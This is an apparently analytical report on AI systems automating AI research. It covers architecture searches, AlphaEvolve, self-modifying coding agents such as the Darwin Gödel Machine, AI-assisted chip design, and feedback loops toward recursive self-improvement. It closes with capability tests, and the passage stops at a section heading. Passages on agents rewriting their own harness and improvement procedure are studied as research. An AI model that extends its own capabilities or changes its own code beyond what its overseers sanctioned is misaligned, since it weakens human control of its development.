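In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network to propose other networks, rewarding it when its proposals scored well. In one experiment, they tested 12,800 image-recognition designs on as many as 800 GPUs at once. This work grew into a field called neural architecture search, which looked like a way to replace human designers.

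Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking designs at random and stopping the weak ones early worked at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on a language benchmark and an image benchmark. Random search that shared weights between candidates set a new record for architecture search on the language benchmark. Much of the human insight had gone into designing the search spaces. Random search probably did well because people had built these spaces from parts that already worked, so many of the possible combinations were good.

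The search space also limits what a program can find. Zoph and Le's program for designing language models searched for better recurrent cells, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every step. The transformer has no recurrence, so it was outside that space, and the program could not have found it however long it ran.

Later searches started from the transformer. An evolutionary search at Google produced the Evolved Transformer in 2019, but it did poorly in tests by Narang and colleagues. *Primer* (2021) describes a more successful search over programs made of basic mathematical operations. On the task used for the search, the resulting model needed less than half the compute of a transformer to reach the same quality. Its designers reported equally large gains in other codebases and on other data. When they removed its changes one by one, they found that the two most dependable were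 squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small convolution (which mixes neighbouring tokens) to attention. In a later test by Zhao and colleagues, the squared activation raised accuracy by 0.5 points, but the gain was not significant after their statistical correction.

Program search has also found an optimiser. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced Lion, which keeps a running average m of past gradients (a gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest). It blends this with the current gradient g, takes only the sign of the result for each parameter and moves the opposite way:

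step = −η × sign(βm + (1 − β)g)

Lion moves every parameter by the same amount η, up or down, apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights. It stores one running average for each parameter, while the standard optimiser, AdamW, stores two, so Lion uses less memory. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, points out that the search produced a rule people can read and analyse. It also warns that a rule found on small tasks may not suit full-scale training.

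### When a language model proposes the code

A language model can write any program, so people no longer have to list the possible designs in advance. It can also draw on much of the published research and read an error message or a failed result before it proposes the next candidate. But *OPTScientist* (2026) explains that, for optimisers, searches over unrestricted code produce many invalid programs, while narrow search spaces yield only local variants of known methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model design a starting architecture and a search space around it, which a conventional algorithm then searches.

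AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that searches over code. In the loop described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a program picks earlier solutions from a database and puts them into a prompt. Two Gemini models then suggest changes, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth. Automatic evaluators run and score the new programs, and the best programs are used in later prompts. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), people usually supply the evaluator, a statement of the problem and a starting program.

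AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made that piece of code (a "kernel") 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Speeding up one component can save at most the time that component takes. A 23% speed-up shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the training run, and removing it altogether would have saved only about 5%.

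AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, widely used code for computing attention, up to 32.5% faster. It found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the right answers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as now a regular tool in TPU design, and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a circuit it proposed has gone into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, in two days instead of months.

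These results have gone into practical use, but the company reports them itself, and neither announcement gives the number of candidates tried or the compute used. The results are also not new architectures. The kernels do the same calculation faster, and the speedup is easy to measure and check.

Setting up an automated search can take much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent months working out hidden constraints and finding goals that would lead the system to valid solutions. People may also narrow the search. In *ArchAgent* (2026), researchers connected AlphaEvolve to a processor simulator in which it could rewrite any file, but for their published results they let it change only the cache rules.

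### Searches for new language-model architectures

Several teams have applied the same approach to linear attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. One such design, DeltaNet, stores its memory in a matrix S and updates it for each token:

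S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k is the token's key, v is its value, and β is the strength of the update. Sk is what the memory S already returns for that key, so DeltaNet adds only the difference between v and Sk.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to improve on DeltaNet. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the results. The system ran 1,773 trials on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other tests. The researchers then scaled up about 150 candidates to 340 million parameters, and five to 1.3 billion. The project used about 20,000 GPU hours.

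The best of the five new designs averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, and 51.04% for DeltaNet. The weakest of the five scored 51.11%, below Mamba2. Every model trained on the same amount of text, but the new designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory. DeltaNet could have processed at least a fifth more text in the same time, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

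Xu and colleagues report that the number of record-setting designs grew steadily with the number of trials, up to 105. This shows that more compute yields more designs that beat a fixed set of older ones, which is easier than making each new design better than the last.

A language model traced the origin of each idea in these designs. It attributed 52% to human papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, it labeled 6.6% of the ideas original. These labels are rough, but they suggest the system mostly recombines and tests what people have published. People began the process by condensing about 100 papers into a knowledge base. A later test used a knowledge base prepared by an AI system instead and got similar results. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, and starts its architecture search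 from a similar collection of human papers.

ASI-Arch immediately discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means that the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible in a search for small improvements, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy showed how small such a search can be. His "autoresearch" project gives an agent one training script, one GPU and one measure of quality. The agent changes the script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes and keeps the change only if the measure improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay, reports that the agent made about 700 attempts and kept 20 changes. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11% and still helped on a model twice as deep. The gain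 is useful, but it came from tuning one small training script. At five minutes each, 700 runs take about 58 GPU hours, a tiny fraction of what ASI-Arch used.

The later *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen copies, each with a profile in a different scientific field, took turns proposing improvements to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear-attention design. In 80 rounds they produced 63 candidates that the system could train and test at 150 million parameters. Designs that needed more computation per token got fewer training tokens, so extra computation could not explain a gain.

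The best candidate, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory, a vector that gives the same background information to every query. One agent introduced the vector, and others refined how it learned. A later version updated the matrix first and the vector second, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. An agent with a background in predictive representations then reversed the order, so that the vector learned first and the matrix corrected the remaining error. This version scored best. The agents used a setback to find a better design, as human researchers do, and they did it without help.

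The researchers then trained the winner at 1.3 billion parameters, where it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Retrieval from artificial texts | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real texts | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The gains are modest and change with model size. The advantage on artificial retrieval fell from 4 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion, while a slight deficit in reasoning became a lead of almost 2 points. Two sizes are too few to tell which gains would last in a much larger model.

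The choice of score also affected which architecture won. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winner predicted one dataset much better but did worse on the other language test, reasoning and retrieval. Autoresearch, which relies on a single measure of text prediction, carries the same risk.

### Agents that rewrite only their harness

Some self-improving systems do not change the architecture. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would change its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

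The system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the records of its test runs, suggests a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins an archive if it works and can still edit code. The system then picks a version from the archive to modify next, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. Weaker versions stay available, since an unimpressive change may lead to a good one later.

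Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Its new features included better editing tools and ways to manage long contexts. Zhang and colleagues found that the system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves. But the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing which agents to modify next. The researchers left retraining the model to future work.

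Later systems have loosened some of these limits. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions in its review of the field, can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. An overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu describes AIDE², a research agent that ran for eight days and found seven successive improvements to itself. On tasks it hadn't practised on, it matched or beat an agent that human engineers had tuned. It too left the underlying model unchanged. Improving their harnesses may make these agents better at searching for architectures, but it doesn't itself produce a new one.

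### What people still supplied

| System | Problem | Score | Limits of the search | Scaling up or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Users state it and provide a starting program | Users usually write the evaluator | The code that users allow it to change | Google puts the results into its chips and software |
| ASI-Arch | Improve on DeltaNet | Loss, benchmarks and a language-model judge | Linear attention, with rules on speed and validity | Researchers chose about 150 designs, then five |
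| Autoresearch | Train a small language model better | One measure of text prediction | One script and five minutes per run | Karpathy tried the changes on a deeper model |
| Liu and colleagues' agents | Improve on Gated DeltaNet-2 | Text prediction, reasoning and retrieval | The memory mechanism, with a limit on training time per step | Researchers trained the winner at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Improve a coding agent | Coding benchmarks | The agent's own code, but not its model | None, since the model stayed the same |

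Some of these contributions look easy to automate. For instance, a program could promote the highest-scoring candidate to a larger run, and people may still make that decision mainly because the run is expensive. Language models have already designed search spaces and prepared a knowledge base. Choosing the problem and the score is harder to automate because those choices are hard to check.

### Whether human-level AI needs a different architecture

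All these searches improve on existing designs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that this approach will never lead to human-level intelligence because language models are the wrong kind of system. In his view, text contains too little information about the physical world, and a system that can plan needs an internal model of the effects of its actions.

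He also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would stay correct. The formula is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Current agents run tests, notice failures and try again, as the A-Evolve-Training system did when it stopped relying on its own metric. His argument about planning and the physical world doesn't depend on this formula.

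LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It can use one part of a video, for example, to predict an abstract description of another part rather than every pixel. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

One reply is that larger language models with better training will be enough. Another is that LeCun may be right about the architecture, but people don't have to invent its replacement. A language model might be good enough at research to find a better kind of system, even if it could never reach human level itself. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar position. Sakana, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, rejects brute-force scaling and wants AI systems to redesign how AI is built. Its ShinkaEvolve system found a new way to balance work between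 the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which is an improvement to a known design. Sakana was also recruiting for its new laboratory when it made this case.

The history of the transformer gives some support to the view that automated search could find major new architectures. The transformer beat earlier translation systems on an existing test after a few days of training on eight GPUs, so an automated search that proposed it could have detected the improvement. A language model that writes code can propose designs with no recurrence, which Zoph and Le's program could not.

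But the next architecture may not do well on existing tests. JEPA, for example, does not predict the next token, so it has no score on the text-prediction measures these searches use. A search would not find it unless a person or another AI system first chose a different measure.

A new design might also show its advantage only at large scale, where searching takes much more compute. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Liu and colleagues' 63 small trials took about 8 × 10^20 operations, only slightly more than the single run at 1.3 billion parameters. Testing all 63 candidates at that larger size would have taken more than fifty times as many operations as the small trials, and 1.3 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

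## Chip design, chip manufacture and the speed of the hardware loop

Larger searches need more computing power. AI developers can get it by using their chips more efficiently, buying more of them or waiting for better ones, which AI systems now help to design. How much that help speeds up self-improvement depends on how long a chip takes to get from an idea to a data centre, and how much of that time is design work.

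### From idea to data centre

Designers of a new AI chip start with its architecture, deciding which calculations it should do well, how much memory it needs and how it will exchange data with other chips. Engineers then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. In verification, they run simulations and formal checks to find out whether the code meets the specification. In physical design, they turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires and adjust it until every signal arrives on time. They then send the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

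According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, each of these stages takes three months or more, and 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for an advanced AI chip. The factory then builds the circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, in hundreds of steps. This takes 16 to 18 weeks, and the whole process from raw silicon to packaged chip takes about six months, according to Silicon Forward's *Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing*, an unsigned trade article.

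When the first chips come back, engineers switch them on, look for faults and write software for them. Fixing a fault in the silicon requires new masks (the stencils for the circuits), another factory run and more packaging, which takes a few months, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Intel went through six versions of its Ice Lake processor before it could ship the chip. After twelve versions of a later processor, Sapphire Rapids, Intel still wasn't ready to ship it in volume.

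OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent example of how long chip development takes. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom for inference (running finished models). The analyst Jon Peddie reports that the project started from scratch in mid-2024 and taped out about 16 months later, in November 2025. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the first chips came online in May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI planned to start deploying them by the end of 2026, with greater capacity in 2027. On that schedule, the project would take about 29 months from start to deployment, including 13 after tape-out.

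| Stage | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | About 7 months for Jalapeño | Design decisions |
| Circuit code, verification and layout | A quarter or more each; 9 months in all for Jalapeño | Design work and simulation |
| Fabrication | 16 to 18 weeks | The factory |
| Packaging | About 2 months | The factory |
| Testing, software and production checks | About 7 months for Jalapeño | Laboratory work, programming and any new versions |
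| Installation | Starts small and grows over the following year | Supply of chips, buildings and power |

Companies release new chips more often than these figures suggest because they work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out, and its third was in development, before the first had entered service. Synopsys (2025), which sells chip-design software, puts the interval between AI chips at 12 months, down from 18–24 months. But each chip still contains decisions made two or more years earlier.

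Mistakes are expensive, so chip companies check designs much more carefully than most software is checked. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, wrote that a next-generation chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Synopsys now says that designing a chip at the most advanced scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip was an early attempt to hand part of physical design to a learning system. It places macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. The program divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time. Conventional software then arranges the small circuits around them, and the program receives a score based on an estimated cost. With the settings used in later tests, the formula was:

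cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

This cost takes little computation and stands in for power, performance and area (PPA), the three standard measures of a chip design, which engineers can measure properly only after they have laid out the whole circuit. AlphaChip learns by trial and error to make placements with a lower cost. Because it receives a score only after placing the last macro, it needs many attempts to learn which placements helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes this weakness.

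In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers claimed that in under six hours the program produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google used the program's layouts in its own chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, the TPUs, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus 7 in a general-purpose processor.

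Other researchers doubted that the learning system deserved the credit. A second team at Google reported in 2022 that simulated annealing did better. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout, keeps the good ones and occasionally accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck. A Google committee declined to publish the study, judging that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have tested the learning system publicly in several rounds and also found that annealing did better. Igor Markov, who had worked on the unpublished Google study, used both sets of results to accuse the *Nature* team of poor research practice.

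Goldie and her co-authors replied that the first public tests had not used their method properly, because the testers had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips. On one processor, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. The testers had also collected practice data with 26 parallel processes instead of the *Nature* team's 512, stopped the training too early and chosen older chip technologies. Goldie and her colleagues reported that in a blind comparison inside Google, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. *Nature* investigated Markov's complaints and in 2024 published an addendum that Goldie and her colleagues say upheld the paper.

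Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's own pre-trained model, 256 data-collecting processes, twice the suggested amount of training and newer chip technology. In nine comparisons, annealing produced better estimated layout quality in six and shorter wiring in seven, while AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts produced better final results than AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial program fewer than three.

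Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the Google researchers were defending their own invention and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google has not released all the data behind the *Nature* results, so outsiders cannot reproduce them exactly. Google's growing use of the layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip helps with its own chips, but the repeated public tests are strong evidence against the claim that AlphaChip generally beats experts or conventional software. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* still treats expert quality as a goal, and proposes that programs learn from human layouts what to aim for.

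Even a decisive win for AlphaChip would have saved little time. The human experts in Cheng and colleagues' tests needed less than 12 hours per design. A production chip may take them weeks, but weeks are a small part of 29 months.

### Language models as circuit designers

Language models can work on the circuit code itself, where the potential savings are larger. OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement of the Jalapeño chip that its models had helped get it "from design to production" in nine months. But the nine months end at tape-out, before production begins.

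According to Tom's Hardware, the nine months also start later, at the first circuit code, whereas Futurum's 18 to 24 months start at the concept. Jalapeño took 16 months from a blank sheet, so the saving may be between two and eight months. That would be a considerable achievement for a company that had never designed a chip, but the saving is much less than half the usual time.

AI was one of several reasons for the speed. The companies also credited close teamwork and Broadcom's long experience with custom chips, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. SemiAnalysis adds money, pragmatic design choices and an exceptional team. Ho told Tom's Hardware that his engineers had avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips in three dimensions. A second version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the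 first, which Tom's Hardware takes as a possible sign of oversights in the original design. If so, fixing them used up some of the time saved before tape-out.

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a post OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes what its models changed in the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI's engineers began using a small model, o3-mini, on the chip in early 2025. OpenAI estimates that the models' proposals reduced the area of the basic logic circuits by about 13% in the vector unit, which handles parallel calculations, and by 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier in the matrix unit took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes worked in the finished chips.

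Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these percentages apply to parts of the chip. If the two units filled half of a chip, the savings would shrink the whole chip by 5% or 6%.

The same post reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics processor that AMD had already heavily optimised. A model rewrote the circuit code, then used Synopsys software to check that each block behaved as before and to measure the trade-offs. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would make the work at least 2.4 times as fast. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture, and has confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

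OpenAI left out much that an outsider would need to judge these results. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not identify the models that worked on AMD's designs. OpenAI also did not name the AMD products, explain how it combined power, performance and area into a single percentage, or explain how it estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a year. It did not give the average gain, the computing power used, the number of failed proposals or the number of engineers who guided the work. The strongest evidence in the post is AMD's decision to manufacture chips with some of the changes, because a chip company has little reason to risk a production design on a change that doesn't help.

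OpenAI also tested successive models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task the model received the existing circuit code and had to make the core faster. The measure was throughput:

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

A change that completes 20% more instructions per cycle but slows the clock by 25% fails, because throughput falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times the original. Designs scored zero if they produced wrong outputs or grew to more than 16 times the original area. The best throughput observed on each core counted as 1.0, so the scores compare the models with one another but not with a human expert. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average on both cores.

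In the other task, the models designed a core from written requirements and chose how data would move through it. All five models scored higher on this task than on improving the existing code. Of OpenAI's results, this is the closest to automated chip architecture. But people had fixed the instruction set, the interfaces and the goal, and OpenAI says the models could leave out features of the original cores that did little for speed. It suggests that a more realistic test would require those features, limit the area more tightly and check timing after physical design. A 32-bit core for small devices is also far simpler than an AI accelerator.

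AI has helped with later stages too. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI sped up verification before tape-out and programming afterwards. Using an Astra model, the team took two months to get good performance from three models that were not in the chip's original production plan. All three were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Google has also used AI in chip design, putting a circuit from its AlphaEvolve system into its next generation of TPUs.

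For the final checks before tape-out, known as sign-off, OpenAI still relied on standard design software. "There's no real alternative today," Ho said. OpenAI is now working with Synopsys on a model trained to use such software the way expert designers do. That could automate more of the design work, but none of these results shortens the months a chip spends in the factory.

### The hardware lottery

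Chips also influence which neural networks succeed. Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight in a network. Their computers ran on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which handled instructions one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run side by side. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do these well. A Google project in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did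 the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

The transformer also benefited from suitable hardware. Companies have since optimised chips for transformers, and a new architecture has to compete on those chips. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a transformer, but current chips run it at 8% of their top speed and the transformer at 40%. Training the new design would take 0.5 × 40/8 = 2.5 times as long, so it would look worse despite its better algorithm.

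Hooker gives the example of the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. As Hooker concedes, nobody can rerun history with different chips, so it is hard to know whether either approach would have won.

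Chip designers depend on existing architectures. A new chip pays off only if its intended use lasts more than about three years, so designers optimise for operations that will probably still be common, such as matrix multiplication. A company is unlikely to pay for a chip suited to an untested architecture, and researchers can hardly test that architecture at full scale without the chip.

Automated searches have the same bias. Autoresearch and the search that found Context-First DeltaNet both limit training time, so they would reject the hypothetical design that needs half the operations. These limits make sense for finding models that run well today, but an AI system that follows them will keep finding designs that suit today's chips.

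*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. AI can make this easier by writing efficient code for unusual designs, and some ideas may look slow only because nobody has spent months programming them well. But better code can't add circuits that a chip lacks, so somebody still has to decide that an unproven architecture deserves its own chip, then wait two years or more to find out whether the decision was right.

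### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. They differ mainly in their delays.

In the software loop, AI finds better architectures, training methods or data, and the developer uses them in the next model. A small experiment can take minutes or days. Training a large model can take months, but it needs no new equipment.

In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design better chips, which then run better AI. Judging by Jalapeño's dates, the delay is more than two years. Chips that depend on new materials take much longer, with a lead time of 10 to 20 years according to Hooker.

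The chip-production loop increases the number of chips. AI could help build and run more factories, for instance by controlling robots. A modern chip factory can cost $10 billion or more and takes years to build and equip, so this loop starts slowly however good the software is.

To compare the software and chip-technology loops, suppose a laboratory completes a software cycle every three months, including running the experiments and training an improved model. It starts its first cycle in July 2024, when work on Jalapeño begins.

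| Date | Jalapeño | Months since the start | Software cycles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Blank sheet | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | First circuit code | 7 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 | 5 |
| May 2026 | First chips running | 22 | 7 |
| December 2026 | First deployment | 29 | 9 |

Nine software cycles fit into one chip generation. Discoveries from the last four come too late to change the silicon without a new version of the chip, though engineers can still change the software that runs on it. In practice, designers must commit to the main features well before tape-out, so they have to guess several cycles ahead what future models will need.

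The gains per generation also differ between software and hardware. The computation needed for a given performance would fall about twelvefold in 29 months if it halved every eight months, as estimated in 2024. At the slower rate for a fixed computing budget, a halving every 13 months, it would fall almost fivefold. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the rival systems. The comparison is rough because the software figures concern training, while the chip runs finished models. The slower software figure also depends heavily on the transformer, and nobody can plan when another invention of that size will come.

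Automation would speed up the hardware loop by less than it speeds up the design work. If AI did the nine months of circuit code, verification and layout instantly, a chip generation would still take 20 months, only 1.45 times as fast as before. If AI also chose the chip architecture instantly, the generation would take 13 months, 2.2 times as fast as before. The software cycle might shrink too, say from three months to one. Then 20 software cycles would fit into a 20-month chip generation, and the hardware loop would be further behind the software despite having sped up.

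Chip companies also have reasons not to release every improvement. Ho doubts that OpenAI will tape out chips in quick succession, because a design only 2% better would not justify replacing the chips already in its data centres. A 2% software improvement is worth having because a developer can install it on every machine at almost no cost.

### Whether self-improvement needs new hardware

Self-improvement can begin without new chips. A-Evolve-Training, for example, completed its four rounds of post-training on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, once AI can do all AI research, software progress could keep accelerating even if the hardware never changed. The paper identifies two obstacles, limited computing power for experiments and months-long training runs, and suggests that better algorithms could reduce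 the computing power that experiments and training require.

That argument assumes less hardware than a real laboratory would have. If a software loop started today, any chip designed with its help would take two years or more to arrive. In the meantime, new chips that companies have already designed would keep arriving, and factories can also make more chips to existing designs. The early stages of self-improvement therefore need neither an AI-designed chip nor a new idea in chip architecture.

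Progress would be harder to sustain with a fixed stock of chips, because much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from innovations whose advantage grew with computing budgets. A laboratory would lose that part of the gain and have to find more improvements that work at its existing scale. Nobody knows how many of these there are. If they run short, progress will depend on the supply of chips, and therefore on factories, electricity and construction, where language models have so far done little to shorten the waits.

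New hardware could be needed earlier if the next major architecture runs badly on today's chips, as neural networks once did on CPUs. An AI system might find in small tests that the architecture is promising, but it couldn't run it at full scale until a company had designed and manufactured suitable hardware. The company would have to bet perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on limited evidence. OpenAI's models have improved circuits whose purpose people had already chosen, but no result here shows an AI system choosing well what new hardware to build.

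## Tests of AI agents on research problems

An agent can finish a software project in hours or days, so its judgement is easier to test on software than on chip design. In some tests, the agent gets working code, a goal and a program that scores every attempt. In others, it gets a goal but chooses its own method. In the most demanding tests, it gets only a research question, and experts judge the paper it writes.

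### Engineering problems with a fixed score

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. METR gave AI agents and human experts the same problems and time limits, and a program scored each solution. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead at eight hours, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts they scored about twice as high as the agents.

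Later models do far better on this kind of problem. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Their changes made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers at a frontier laboratory have already removed most of the obvious waste from their own code, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's faster code cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Anthropic's figures are better evidence of how much its models improved in eleven months.

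*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other fixed-score tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of a GPT-2-class model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. On all such tasks, an agent can tell from the score when something it tried was useless, and then try something else.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

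OpenAI uses several tests of this kind to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the lower of the two warning levels in the company's safety framework. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to outside users. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

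OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | Task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out from code and logs why 41 experiments at OpenAI failed | Finding the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for an OpenAI chip | Beating the speed of a reference program, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | Time taken to reach a set accuracy |
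| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained language model at a given task | Performance after a fixed amount of time and computation |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition | Rank against reference solutions on unseen examples |

The debugging test requires the most judgement, because the model has to interpret an experiment that went wrong. But it can include only failures that somebody has already explained, since otherwise nobody could mark the model's diagnosis. The test also has only 41 cases. If a model solves half of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so modest differences between models mean little.

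The NanoGPT task resembles Karpathy's autoresearch project. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi calls the rise in the NanoGPT score "a huge jump" and a sign of how quickly AI becomes very helpful at a task once the AI is good enough. He doubts that the five tests give a full picture by themselves, but thinks they are sufficient when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

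OpenAI released a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day, and it did not reach the "High" level. The two models score almost the same on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but differ substantially on several other tests, so a general score can miss differences in research ability.

The rating is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do useful research engineering. It is weaker evidence about research taste, because none of the five tests requires a model to choose a question or decide whether a finding is worth pursuing.

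### A given goal and an open method

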